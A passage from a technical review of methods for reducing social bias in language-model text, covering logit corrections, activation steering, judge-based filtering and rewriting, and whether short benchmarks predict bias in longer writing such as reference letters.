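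In the static results, setting γ = 1 should give nearly the same answers as leaving out the context, because the formula then cancels the context completely. But the stereotype rate was 31.7 percent with γ = 1 and 18.5 percent without the context, and Xia does not explain the difference.

The method was less effective on other tests. Xia describes reductions of 62 to 70 percent across all datasets, but the published scores for two of them, Winogender and BBQ, fell by only 24 and 23 percent. None of the tests involved free writing. In a reference letter, the "context" that triggers the stereotype is often the person's gender. Removing it from the prompt produces the masked prompt discussed earlier, which has the same weaknesses.

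### Why equal words need not make equal passages

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(text | a) = p(w₁ | a) × p(w₂ | a, w₁) × p(w₃ | a, w₁, w₂) × …

If each next word had the same probability for women and men, whatever words came before it, then each whole text would have the same probability too. Real corrections only come close to this, and the small differences that remain add up. Suppose a letter has 20 places where the model chooses between a warm word and a capable one, and it picks the warm word 52 percent of the time for women and 48 percent for men, a gap of 4 points. Warm words will then be the majority in 48 percent of the letters for women and 34 percent of the letters for men, a gap of 14 points.

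That calculation treats the choices as independent, but in real text each word influences the ones after it, so correcting one word can also reduce bias in later words. Liang and colleagues found that after they corrected the first word strongly linked to a group, the rest of the text was much less biased even without further correction.

Testing single words or sentences can also hide a difference between whole letters. For example, a model might write two-sentence letters in which each sentence is agentic half the time, for both women and men. If the two sentences always match in the men's letters and never match in the women's, half of the men's letters are agentic throughout and none of the women's are. Counting agentic sentences would show no gap. Neither would testing only the first sentence, which is roughly what a test of the next word after a fixed opening does.

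The reverse can also happen. With Llama and the two small models, the next-word probabilities for different groups moved apart while the texts became more equal in regard. If a model always described women as teachers and men as engineers, a classifier that scores only respect might rate the two sets of texts the same.

The software also has to evaluate each word before the sentence is finished. When it lowers the probability of "warm", the sentence might have continued "warm, but above all the best surgeon we have". Schick and colleagues suggest that beam search can help somewhat, because it compares longer stretches of text before choosing one.

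Complete parity at every word would also be undesirable. After "Maria is a surgeon, and", the model should give "she" a much higher probability than "he". Unless the software exempts pronouns, CAFIE's formula treats the difference in the probability of "she" after a woman's name and after a man's like any other gap. If that probability is 0.30 after Maria's name and 0.01 after a man's, a strength of 1,000 reduces the 0.30 to 0.003, and the letter may well go on to call Maria "he".

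## Can bias be reduced by changing the model's internal activations?

A language model processes text through a stack of layers before it scores the next token. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 of them. At every layer, each token is represented by a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds its own contribution to the list. Software can change the activations partway through this process instead of correcting the logits at the end. This requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models do not have.

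### Building a steering vector

The usual method adds a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations at one layer. Dubey (2025), in *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation*, uses its simplest form. The software runs the model on biased and unbiased examples and subtracts the averages:

v = (average activation for unbiased examples) − (average activation for biased examples)

During generation, it replaces the activation *a* at that layer with

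a′ = a + λv

where λ is the strength. Imagine activations with only two numbers. If the unbiased examples average (2, 4) and the biased ones (6, 3), the vector is (−4, 1). An activation of (5, 2) becomes (1, 3) at a strength of 1. At a strength of 5 it becomes (−15, 7), which is far from anything the model produced in either set.

The vector picks up every difference between the two sets of examples. If the biased examples happened to be less formal, the vector will also make the text more formal. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that an accidental topic or style can enter the text this way and degrade it.

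Adding the same vector to every activation does not directly target the conditional gap, the difference between what a model writes about one group and about another. Suppose the activation is (5, 2) in a letter about a woman and (3, 2) in one about a man. Adding (−4, 1) to both gives (1, 3) and (−1, 3), which are as far apart as before. Later layers may react differently to the new values, so the gap in the finished letters can still change. Removing the direction that separates the groups, as Liang and colleagues did just before GPT-2's logits, targets the gap directly. In this example, it would change both activations to (0, 2).

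Dubey's own test was small, using GPT-2 Large with 70 neutral and 70 biased statements. A simple classifier separated the two kinds perfectly using the activations at one layer. But a typical neutral statement was about an engineer solving a problem, and a typical biased one was about women in general, so the classifier may have learned to detect generalizations about groups. Given the opening "Women are not suitable for", the steered model continued with "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be". Dubey counts this as a success, though the continuation makes little sense and still favors men.

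### Steering compared with other methods

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison on Mistral 7B Instruct, a model from 2023. They built one vector for each of eight kinds of bias, each from 300 pairs of prompts. The prompts came from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions such as whether David Li or Timothy Schneider was driving a speeding car. The two prompts in a pair were identical except for the answer letter at the end, and one of the two answers was less stereotypical. Steering worked best at layers 13 and 14, with an average strength of about 1.6. At higher strengths, accuracy on BBQ fell again.

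They compared steering to instructing the model to be fair and to fine-tuning, which here meant training a small set of extra parameters on the same BBQ data. They also tested a method they call Self-Debias, which is not the one Schick and colleagues proposed. In their method, the model wrote several candidate answers, judged each for bias, and returned the first that passed. The table averages the published scores over the kinds of bias, and a higher score is always better.

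| | No treatment | Instruction | Self-check | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 52.1 | 61.1 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 65.0 |
| CLEAR-Bias | 68.5 | 73.7 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| StereoSet | 70.6 | 67.3 | – | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 50.7 | 34.4 | 41.0 | 27.3 | 46.8 |

None of these tests requires the model to write a passage of free text. BBQ and MMLU are multiple choice. StereoSet compares ready-made sentences, and the score used here rewards both neutrality and fluency. CLEAR-Bias mixes multiple choice with sentence completion, and its prompts use tricks meant to provoke a biased answer.

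Steering did best of the four treatments on seven of the eight kinds of bias in BBQ, but worst on religion. Its StereoSet score for religion was also lower than the untreated model's. The instruction lowered the general knowledge score by 16 points, a surprisingly large drop for a single sentence, which suggests that this old model handled instructions poorly. Steering's lead might be smaller on a newer model.

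### Steering only when a detector finds bias

Steering every prompt can spoil answers that were already fine. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, therefore add a detector, a simple classifier that reads the activation of the prompt's last token:

ŷ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

The software learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. A value of ŷ near 1 means unbiased. The software adds the steering vector to the activation only if ŷ is below 0.5. The vector comes from only 110 pairs of BBQ questions. In each pair, one prompt ends with the stereotypical answer and the other with an answer such as "not enough information".

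Li and colleagues tested FairSteer on six models. The first two columns of results show accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The last column shows a bias score from 0 to 100, which GPT-4 assigned to free-text continuations of 400 prompts about social groups.

| Model | BBQ, accuracy | UNQOVER, accuracy | Free text, bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.2 → 46.3 | 7.0 → 19.7 | 21.2 → 20.4 |
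| Llama 2 13B | 48.6 → 74.0 | 34.0 → 53.0 | 23.4 → 19.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 → 90.2 | 20.8 → 58.0 | 19.4 → 19.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3 → 65.4 | 16.2 → 43.1 | 17.7 → 15.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 63.7 → 77.7 | 41.4 → 49.1 | 20.3 → 14.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2 → 73.4 | 33.1 → 54.1 | 22.8 → 21.9 |

The gains on multiple choice are large, but the detector was trained on the same collection of BBQ questions. Much of the gain also depended on the detector, and without it the vector lowered Llama 3's accuracy on BBQ from 71.0 to 62.2 percent. A vector built from pairs like these may push a model to answer that it doesn't know, even on the half of BBQ questions that contain the answer. Such answers raise scores on UNQOVER, because its questions never contain enough information to answer them.

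In free text, the average bias score fell by about 11 percent, from 20.8 to 18.5, but Llama 3's score barely changed. Toxicity rose slightly in Llama 2 7B and Mistral, although Li and colleagues describe it as improving too. When given their example prompt, which attacks transgender men, the untreated model's response agreed with the attack and the steered model's response objected. That is an improvement, but it concerns agreement with an insult rather than differences in how a model writes about two groups in matched prompts.

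A separate team compared FairSteer with instructions on free text. Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGym*, gave five models 92 prompts for each of several national stereotypes, such as that people from a certain country are always late. Another model rated how strongly each response expressed the stereotype, from 0 to 3. When human readers preferred one of two responses as less stereotypical, the ratings agreed with them 88 percent of the time. They also tried 66 prompts about other stereotypes, which their methods had not encountered. These are averages over the five models:

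| | Main stereotypes | Other stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1.18 | 0.42 |
| Instruction | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Instruction with explanation | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| FairSteer | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| BiasGym steering | 0.51 | 0.03 |

On the main set, FairSteer did worse than a plain instruction, and BiasGym's own steering method did better than both. It first teaches the model an invented word for a country whose people fit the stereotype, then builds the vector from stereotyped and neutral paragraphs. The method keeps the instruction with explanation in the prompt, so the steering itself accounts for the drop from 0.75 to 0.51.

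A method can lower the rating without having found the source of the bias. In another experiment, Islam and colleagues switched off attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Switching off heads they had linked to the stereotypes lowered the average rating from 1.18 to 0.87, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered it to 1.03. Nearly half of the reduction therefore came from disturbing the model, regardless of which heads were switched off. FairSteer lowered the rating on these prompts only slightly more than switching off random heads did.

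### Finding single neurons

A finer method changes individual neurons, the single numbers in an activation. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, begin by finding words that make a model guess a person's group with confidence. They measure this with entropy:

H = −Σ p(group) × log₂ p(group)

If the model assigns equal probability to "male" and "female" given a word, the entropy H is 1 bit. If the split is 90 to 10, H is 0.47 bits, so the word is more strongly associated with one gender. For Llama 3.1 8B, the adjectives with the lowest entropy for gender included "gentle" and "nurturing".

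The software then raises each neuron from zero to its usual value in small steps and adds up the resulting changes in a measure of bias. In effect, the neuron's score is

score = (bias with the neuron at its usual value) − (bias with the neuron at zero)

One version of the score measures how confidently the model infers a group from a word, and the other measures how much its choice of word depends on the group. The software sets the highest-scoring neurons to a constant value just before the model calculates its logits.

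On WinoBias, where the model fills in a missing "he" or "she", the second version cut the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical answers from 91 percentage points to 3 in Llama 3.2 3B. On BBQ, it raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 54.5 to 74.5 percent on questions without enough information to answer, and lowered it by about 2 points on questions that contained the answer. A prompting method reached 87.7 percent on the first kind of question but lowered accuracy by 18 points on the second. All of these tests use fixed choices or a single missing word.

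Lin and colleagues point out that a model that had lost all ability would look perfectly fair, because it would answer at random for every group. An earlier neuron method had a similar problem on WinoBias. It almost eliminated the gap in Llama 3.2, but 13 percent of the model's answers were then neither of the two pronouns. To check their own method, Lin and colleagues compared it with fixing randomly chosen neurons, which they did 50 times. The neurons their method selected generally gave fairer results.

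### Information that a model holds but may not use

Both FairSteer and Dubey's method rely on classifiers that can detect bias from the activations. But a classifier can detect information that has no effect on the text. Suppose the activations are two numbers, the first encoding a person's gender and the second encoding the setting, and later layers use only the second. A classifier could identify the gender every time, but changing the first number would not change the text.

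Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) raise this objection to FairSteer in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*. To test whether an activation causes an output, researchers have to change the activation and observe the effect. Activation patching involves running the model on two inputs that differ in one attribute, copying an activation from one run into the other, and measuring the change in the output. Yahia and colleagues used a version of this method to restore a model's preference for stereotypical sentences.

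The framework applies this idea in four steps. It creates a counterpart of each record with the race changed, looks for the layer that matters most, separates the part of race's effect that passes through that layer, and then steers there. The vector is the difference between the activations for the real and the changed record. The measure of unfairness is

effect of race = average of |p(outcome | changed record) − p(outcome | real record)|

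Anderson and colleagues tested this approach on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables and writes no text. They used one dataset on urinary infections in 1,686 children and another on reoffending among 6,172 defendants. They built four vectors and applied each to both datasets. The effect of race fell by 2 to 15 percentage points in seven of the eight cases and rose by 16.5 points in the other. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points in the case with the largest reduction. Vectors built from counterparts in which a language model had also adjusted related details reduced the effect less, but lowered accuracy by at most 2 points.

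The search for the right layer was less successful. Switching off the chosen layer removed only 1.6 percent of the effect of race, so the steering may work without that layer being the main source of the bias.

### Swapping a son for a daughter

Muthukumarana and colleagues tested cause and effect in free text with the bedtime stories, using Llama 3.2 3B and 96 combinations of country and narrator. A classifier given the activation of the prompt's last token could tell whether the story was for a son or a daughter with 99.75 to 100 percent accuracy, depending on the layer.

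They then copied that activation from the daughter's prompt into the son's, and the reverse, and let the model write. Any large disturbance might alter a story, so they also made random changes of the same size:

effect = (word rate after the swap) − (word rate after a random change)

They did this separately at layers 7, 14 and 21, with five stories for each condition. Three layers, two kinds of words and two directions of swapping gave 12 comparisons. None was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value after correction for multiple tests was 0.744.

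Unmodified stories for sons had 4.8 more agency words and 9.0 fewer communion words per 1,000 than those for daughters. If the swapped activation carried the whole difference, a son's story with the daughter's activation should have lost about 4.8 agency words per 1,000, but the estimates ranged from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 0.6. Eight of the 12 estimates went in the opposite direction from what transferring the stereotype would produce.

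The experiment did not find an effect, and the confidence intervals rule out a transfer of even a quarter of the communion gap at any of the three layers. The agency gap was only about half as large, so the intervals allow for a larger fraction of it to have transferred. At layer 14, a transfer of half the agency gap remains possible.

But the swap changed only one token's activation, at one layer, once, before the story began. The word for the child's gender was still in the prompt, and the model could attend to it again for every new token. Gender might also influence the text through other layers or many positions. The result therefore shows only that near-perfect decoding at a point in the network is a poor reason to expect an edit there to change the text. Information about gender may still matter, and steering at every token might still work.

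Edits to activations have worked better on decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), models chose whom to interview for a job, and adding realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points by race or gender. Neutralizing the directions for race and gender reduced the gaps to always below 2.5 points and usually below 1. A decision may take a single word, while a story gives the model hundreds more chances to use the prompt. Even in short outputs, however, edits may not remove all the bias. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) removed the gender direction from models that recommend products or media, and concluded that it was not the only source of the differences in their recommendations.

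### Does steering damage the text?

Xia, who tried steering before turning to corrections of the logits, reports the most severe failure. The steering vector was the average difference over 500 pairs of prompts, applied at layer 16. At every strength from 1 to 10, 97 percent of the outputs were invalid. Xia calls this "generative collapse" and attributes it to a conflict with the model's safety training.

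"Invalid" here means that the model did not answer A, B or C, so the figure does not measure the quality of free text. Islam and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B, a model from the same family, without any loss on MMLU, so Xia's result may reflect the particular vector, layer or strengths used.

Milder damage is common, however. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which covers many behaviors besides bias, reports an average coherence score of 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) attributes such damage to strong or repeated steering, which pushes the activations away from those the model normally produces and makes the text repetitive. Rescaling each steered activation to its original length helps.

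Steering also does subtler damage. According to *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), steered text becomes more ambiguous, more contradictory and less formal, and it offers less evidence. Any of these changes would weaken a reference letter. Adding a second vector to counteract such a change worked 78 percent of the time.

Tests of general knowledge can miss these problems. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that scores for knowledge or fluency did not predict a loss of coherence, so the stable MMLU results for FairSteer and BiasGym are weak evidence that the text stayed coherent. It also found that suppressing a trait damaged text less than exaggerating one, which is encouraging for work on reducing bias.

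The broadest comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), favors prompting over steering. On the two models tested, no steering method achieved a stronger intended effect than a prompt without also causing more side effects.

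## Can biased text be filtered or rewritten during generation?

Users of commercial models can only send and receive text, but they can still correct bias in two ways. Software can have the model write several versions of a passage and discard the most biased ones, or it can send a passage back and ask for changes. Both methods need a way to find the bias, usually a second language model, called a judge model, that scores the text for fairness and quality.

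### Filtering a text as it grows

A biased remark early in a text can shape everything after it. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFilter*, therefore describe software that filters in stages:

1. The model writes several openings of 128 tokens each.
2. A judge scores them, and the software keeps the best four.
3. The model extends the survivors by another 128 tokens, giving up to eight candidates.
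4. The judge scores the longer texts, and the software again keeps the best four.
5. When the texts reach 512 tokens, the software returns the one with the highest score.

Keeping several texts during generation means that an opening that scores 0.3 may still be chosen over one that scores 0.4 if it continues better. Ideally, an opening that calls a nurse "too delicate for night shifts" would be dropped immediately, so that no later text builds on it.

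The judge compares two copies of a Llama 3 model, one of which the researchers trained to prefer fairer texts. The score adds up how much that training changed the probability of each token, where *k* is the token's position:

score = Σ (1 ÷ k) × ln [ p_trained(token k) ÷ p_original(token k) ]

The factor 1 ÷ *k* gives the first 128 of 512 tokens about 80 percent of the total weight. A stereotype in the last paragraph therefore has little effect on the score, though it can still determine which of two texts with the same beginning scores better.

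The training data came from five models' responses to 6,000 prompts built from sentences such as "I think [group] are the worst". GPT-4 rated the bias of each response from 0 to 99, and the most and least biased responses to each prompt formed a pair. After a second rating and a check by people, 4,195 pairs remained.

The researchers tested the filter on open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. One test, CEB, has 800 prompts that ask a model to continue a text or reply to a message. GPT-4 rated the responses on the same scale, and the table shows its average ratings across age, gender, race and religion. The other test, FairMT, has 900 longer dialogues of six types, and the last column shows the average share of biased answers across those types.

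| Model | Continuing a text | Replying | Biased answers in dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0 → 8.9 | 13.4 → 9.5 | 76% → 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.5 → 10.5 | 17.1 → 14.7 | 66% → 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.3 → 16.8 | 16.0 → 11.0 | 74% → 45% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.0 → 15.9 | 19.5 → 13.0 | 93% → 74% |
| GPT-4o | 13.2 → 10.4 | – | 64% → 47% |

On the four open models in the table, the filter usually did better than the study's six other methods, which included using a pair of small guide models and prompting the model to rewrite its own text.

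The GPT-4 ratings in the first two columns need careful interpretation. GPT-4 was instructed to reserve scores below 40 for neutral and respectful text, so the average text was already in the lowest band before filtering. GPT-4 also rated the training pairs under the same instructions, so the filter was evaluated by the same method used to train it. A separate classifier of regard provides some independent support, with Mistral's average for continued texts rising from 0.48 to 0.56.

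Many of the prompts invite prejudice, such as one that begins "I don't like eighteen-year-old parents". Without the filter, Qwen described such parents as reckless, and with it, Qwen wrote that maturity does not necessarily depend on age. As with FairSteer, this improvement does not show that the conditional gap is smaller.

With eight candidates at each step, the model writes up to 4,096 tokens to produce a 512-token text, and the judge must score every candidate. Cheng and colleagues measured running time on a single Nvidia A800 GPU and found that segments of about 128 tokens gave the best balance between time and bias. Shorter segments take more time, and longer ones leave fewer points at which the judge can intervene. Fluency mostly stayed steady or improved, although Mistral's perplexity on continued texts rose from 6.0 to 8.5.

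### A judge for every word

Ur Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, tests three schemes that intervene at single words. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores a proposed word from 0 to 1 for fairness and for fluency, and the software combines the two when it chooses between words:

score = 0.6 × fairness + 0.4 × fluency

One prompt describes a new lead surgeon entering an operating room and ends with "all the nurses immediately looked to". Without debiasing, GPT-4o-mini continues with "him".

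In the simplest scheme, the model proposes several words and the software keeps the one with the highest combined score for fairness and fluency. Suppose "him" scores 0.30 for fairness, "her" scores 0.92, and both score 0.95 for fluency. The combined scores are then 0.56 for "him" and 0.93 for "her", so the software should choose "her". In the published run it still chose "him", presumably because "her" was not among the three words the model proposed.

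In critique and revision, the judge writes a short critique when a word's fairness score is too low, and the model then revises the word. For example, if the model generates "him" and the score falls below the threshold of 0.8, the judge might write that the word reinforces the stereotype that surgeons must be male. The model then generates "her", which passes, and the loop stops.

The remaining scheme has the model audit its own word against eight principles, one of which forbids reinforcing gender stereotypes about roles and abilities. The model flags "him" as breaking this principle and changes it to "her". Ur Raheem presents this scheme as needing no judge. In the published procedure, however, a revision replaces the earlier word only if the judge scores it higher, so the experiment doesn't show how well the self-audit works alone.

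The main test had 200 sentences with one word missing, half in English and half in Urdu, covering eight kinds of bias. These are the average fairness scores for English:

| Model | No treatment | Best of eight | Critique and revision | Self-audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
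| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Critique and revision raised the score by up to 0.39 (the paper rounds this to 0.40), and by 0.25 to 0.30 in Urdu. Picking the best of eight candidates hardly helped. Ur Raheem attributes this to the small models, which generated nearly the same word eight times, so the judge had nothing to choose between.

All four models could follow a critique, but the strongest, GPT-4o-mini, was clearly better at auditing itself. It gained 0.24 from the self-audit in English, while Llama gained 0.01. The difference was wider in free text, where each model wrote 20 words after each of ten English prompts. GPT-4o-mini's fairness score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65 with either critique or self-audit, and its text stayed reasonably fluent. The small models' fluency fell sharply, to as low as 0.14 out of 1 for Llama. Any model has difficulty writing fluently when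 asked for one word at a time, and even without critique or self-audit, GPT-4o-mini wrote "him for guidance with expectation instructing them confidently".

Several of the ten prompts are about prejudice. In one, a young Black man in a hoodie enters an expensive shop, and the prompt ends as the security guard reacts. A story in which the guard follows him may be meant to criticize racism, but a judge that lowers the score for each suspicious word could turn it into a story in which nothing happens.

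### When the judge grades its own choices

The same judge guided the revisions and produced these scores. The loop stops when the text scores at least 0.8 or the attempts run out, so the final average of around 0.9 is partly a result of the design.

Choosing the highest-scoring word also inflates scores. Suppose eight words are equally fair, but the judge's scores for them contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the eight scores will be about 0.14 too high on average, so the text will seem fairer although nothing has improved. Scores from a different judge, with different errors, would not show this gain.

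GPT-4o-mini was also judging words it had written itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge in a medical test ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding the names of the models removed only about 8 percent of the effect, and style may explain why the rest remained. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story requirements, which carry no trace of anyone's style. The preference disappeared when the judges did not know whose selection they were reading. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a judge may pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, so a fair test has to check how often it would pick an equally poor answer from another model.

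Ur Raheem's results show no obvious favoritism, since the judge gave Llama's revised words the same average score as its own. The circular grading is a bigger problem, and no people rated the texts. A second judge model would help, but it might miss the same things as the first. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that judges given no particular profile tend to agree most with white, college-educated raters.

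### What the checks cost

Most words in a text, such as "the" or "walked", carry no stereotype. To avoid checking them all in full, Ur Raheem adds a gate. After proposing a word, the model answers yes or no to the question of whether the word could reinforce a stereotype in this context. Only a "yes" starts the full procedure. The expected number of calls to the writing model is then

calls per word = 1 (write) + 1 (gate) + φ × (extra calls when the gate fires)

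where φ is the share of words that the gate flags. For picking the best of three, with a separate call for each candidate, the gate saves calls only if φ is below one third, because the method needs three calls per word without it. The firing rates are Ur Raheem's, and the last column follows from the formula:

| Model | Words flagged | Calls per word (3 without the gate) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5% | 2.2 |
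| GPT-4o-mini | 13% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.5% | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95.5% | 4.9 |

Gemma flagged almost everything, so the gate added more computation than it saved. Software built into the model could avoid some of these calls by reading the three most likely words from a single calculation, but an outside user usually has to call the model three times.

The judge's calls count too. These are the measured totals for GPT-4o-mini in free text, with calls to the writer and the judge added together:

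| Scheme | Calls per word | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three | 4.65 | 2.58 |
| Critique and revision | 2.23 | 2.72 |
| Self-audit | 4.05 | 3.04 |

The gate makes critique and revision use more compute, because this scheme seldom needs a second attempt. It calls the writer 1.08 times per word without the gate and 2.21 times with it. The gate cuts the judge's calls by more than half, so it could save compute overall if each judge call takes much more than a writer call. But it also reduces the improvement in fairness.

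These methods are all slower than ordinary use. A chatbot can write a 300-word letter in a single call, while critique and revision, at 2.23 calls per word, would take about 670 calls.

### Gaps that no single text shows

In the surgeon example, the judge gave the version with "her" a perfect score. Suppose that without rewriting, the model writes "him" in 90 of 100 such stories and "her" in the other 10. If the software changes every "him" to "her", all 100 surgeons will be women, which is further from an even split than before. Every story would still pass because the judge scores each one separately.

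The same problem affects the invented office's letters, in which "leader" appears for 30 percent of men and 18 percent of women. A judge that checks each letter for bias should accept them all, so the gap stays at 12 points. A judge that selects for forceful letters can widen the gap. If the software discards half of the letters without "leader" for both men and women, the word will appear in 46 percent of the remaining letters about men and 31 percent of those about women.

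Wan and Chang ran into this difficulty with selective rewriting. Their classifier labels the communal sentences in a finished text, and the model rewrites only those to sound more agentic. For example, a professor who was "always willing to help her students" becomes one who gives insightful feedback that drives academic excellence.

Rewriting was tested with three models on 96 prompts for each of three kinds of text. Across the nine combinations of model and text, it reduced the average variance in agency between groups from 43.1 to 34.5, while a fairness instruction on the same prompts raised it to 47.8. Rewriting gave the lowest bias in five of the nine combinations but increased it in three.

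One of those three was Mistral's reviews of professors. The table gives the percentage of agentic sentences before and after rewriting:

| Professors | Men | Women | Men's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 47.9 → 64.7 | 44.4 → 61.1 | 3.5 → 3.6 |
| Black | 42.0 → 68.7 | 38.0 → 51.3 | 4.0 → 17.3 |
| Hispanic | 40.4 → 54.7 | 35.6 → 59.7 | 4.8 → −5.0 |
| Asian | 44.1 → 62.6 | 40.1 → 62.6 | 4.0 → 0.0 |

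Every group's reviews became more agentic, but the increase was twice as large for Black men as for Black women. With only about a dozen prompts per group, chance may explain part of the difference. But the method does nothing to prevent such a gap, because the software never compares one review with another.

Rewriting can also add claims that nobody has checked. Here it replaces a statement that the professor is willing to help with a claim that her feedback drives excellence, which would be an invented achievement in a real reference letter. Gallegos and colleagues point out that even deciding which texts to rewrite is a value judgment, and this method is based on the assumption that warmth is what needs fixing.

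Measuring the gap across many texts reveals more, but a smaller gap can still be a mixed result. In *InsideOut* (2025), models wrote scripts for interviews with people from ten countries, and a judge recorded whether the interviewer sounded like an insider or an outsider. In the mitigation test, GPT-4o's interviewer never sounded like an outsider in the American scripts, but did in 81 percent of the scripts about Papua New Guinea. The researchers then had one model agent criticize each script and another revise it. The standard deviation between countries fell from 22.6 points to 8.0, mainly because the share of American scripts with an outsider's tone rose from zero to 66 percent. The average share for the other nine countries also rose, from 61 to 87 percent. An interviewer who assumes no shared background may well be more professional, but the revisions did not give people from other countries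 the insider's treatment that Americans had received.

### Comparing texts in pairs

A judge that compares two texts from matched prompts can find differences that neither text shows alone. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) gives an example in which one text recommends a master's degree in computer science and the other a degree in engineering management. Both are sensible career advice, and the texts scored 0.95 out of 1 on a common similarity measure, but comparing their individual claims revealed the difference. If women regularly get the first suggestion and men the second, the model's advice implies that women need technical training and men are ready to lead.

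A single pair proves little, because a model's answers also change for trivial reasons. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave DeepSeek-R1 919 medical questions about patients. Changing the patient's gender changed the answer in 14.9 percent of cases, but rewording one sentence changed it in 14.1 percent. They therefore recommend measuring

excess difference = (change after swapping the attribute) − (change after a paraphrase of similar size)

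If software corrected every difference between matched texts, it would mostly be correcting noise. Comparing matched texts can still reveal real bias. Yang and colleagues applied this comparison to a test in which models guess people's jobs from short biographies, and found a small but clear effect of gender.

A filter could compare letters written for two names and choose the pair that matches best. Suppose the model writes three letters for Kelly, with 40, 50 and 60 percent agentic sentences, and three for Joseph, with 50, 60 and 70 percent. Choosing the most agentic letter for each leaves a gap of 10 points, while choosing two letters at 50 percent, or two at 60, leaves no gap. However, someone who needs only Kelly's letter would have to generate Joseph's as well. BiasFilter, Ur Raheem's schemes and selective rewriting do not include this matching step.

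*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies a similar idea in training, by evening out the expected rewards for the two prompts in a matched pair. This avoids writing everything twice, but only a developer can do it. The researchers also had to label about 2,500 pairs by whether the person's group should affect the answer. A filter based on pairs would need the same information.

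## How can one tell whether the text has become fairer?

Much of the evidence for the methods described so far comes from short tests, such as multiple-choice questions. Someone who uses a model to write reference letters needs to know whether the letters have become fairer. A good score on a short test helps that person only if it predicts less bias in longer texts.

### Do short tests predict longer texts?

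In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) compared a short test of gender bias about jobs with longer writing tasks. The short test gives a model two words, such as "accountant is", and adds up the probabilities that a male word ("he", "boy") or a female word ("she", "girl") comes next. It covers 40 jobs, half done mostly by men and half mostly by women. The researchers then had the models write three kinds of longer text about the same jobs: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, profiles of imaginary product users, and reading exercises for people learning English. They collected 30 or 64 texts per job and task, depending on the model, and classed each text as male or female by its pronouns.

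They calculated the same three scores for every task, averaging over the jobs:

neutrality = average of |male share − female share|

skew = average of (male share − female share)

stereotype = average of (share that fits the job's stereotype − share that goes against it)

If a model described only men in jobs that men mostly do and only women in all other jobs, neutrality and stereotype would both be 1 and skew would be 0.

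Seven models took both kinds of test: three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. The table shows how well the short test predicted the order of the models on each longer task. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
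| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation is 0.12. But with only seven models, even a correlation of 0.57 could easily be due to chance, and the study could have missed a moderate relationship. The study gives no reason to trust the short test as a substitute for longer texts, but it doesn't prove the test useless. In an earlier version of the paper, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) took the stereotype score from a pronoun puzzle instead and also found no correspondence.

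The model with the lowest score on the short test did not have the lowest score on the longer task in any of the nine comparisons. Picking models at random would give the same result about a quarter of the time. The researchers also treated the lowest score as the best even when it was negative, so a model that wrote only about women would have counted as the least biased on skew.

The longer tasks did not predict one another either. The average correlations between them ranged from 0.04 to 0.18, so a developer who switches from the short test to bedtime stories still can't assume that the result holds for user profiles. All of these scores measure who appears in a text, so the study leaves open whether short tests predict the conditional gap, meaning the difference in how a model describes people.

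Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, turned BBQ, the multiple-choice test used in many of the steering experiments, into a set of story openings. In one, a man and a woman both leave graduate school. One of them plans to marry and adopt children, and the other has an opportunity to work for an uncle. The model continues the story, and GPT-4 reads the result and works out which of the two was the man. Each item runs twice with the man and the woman in reverse order, so a model that simply assigns the parts in order of mention counts as neutral. The bias score is

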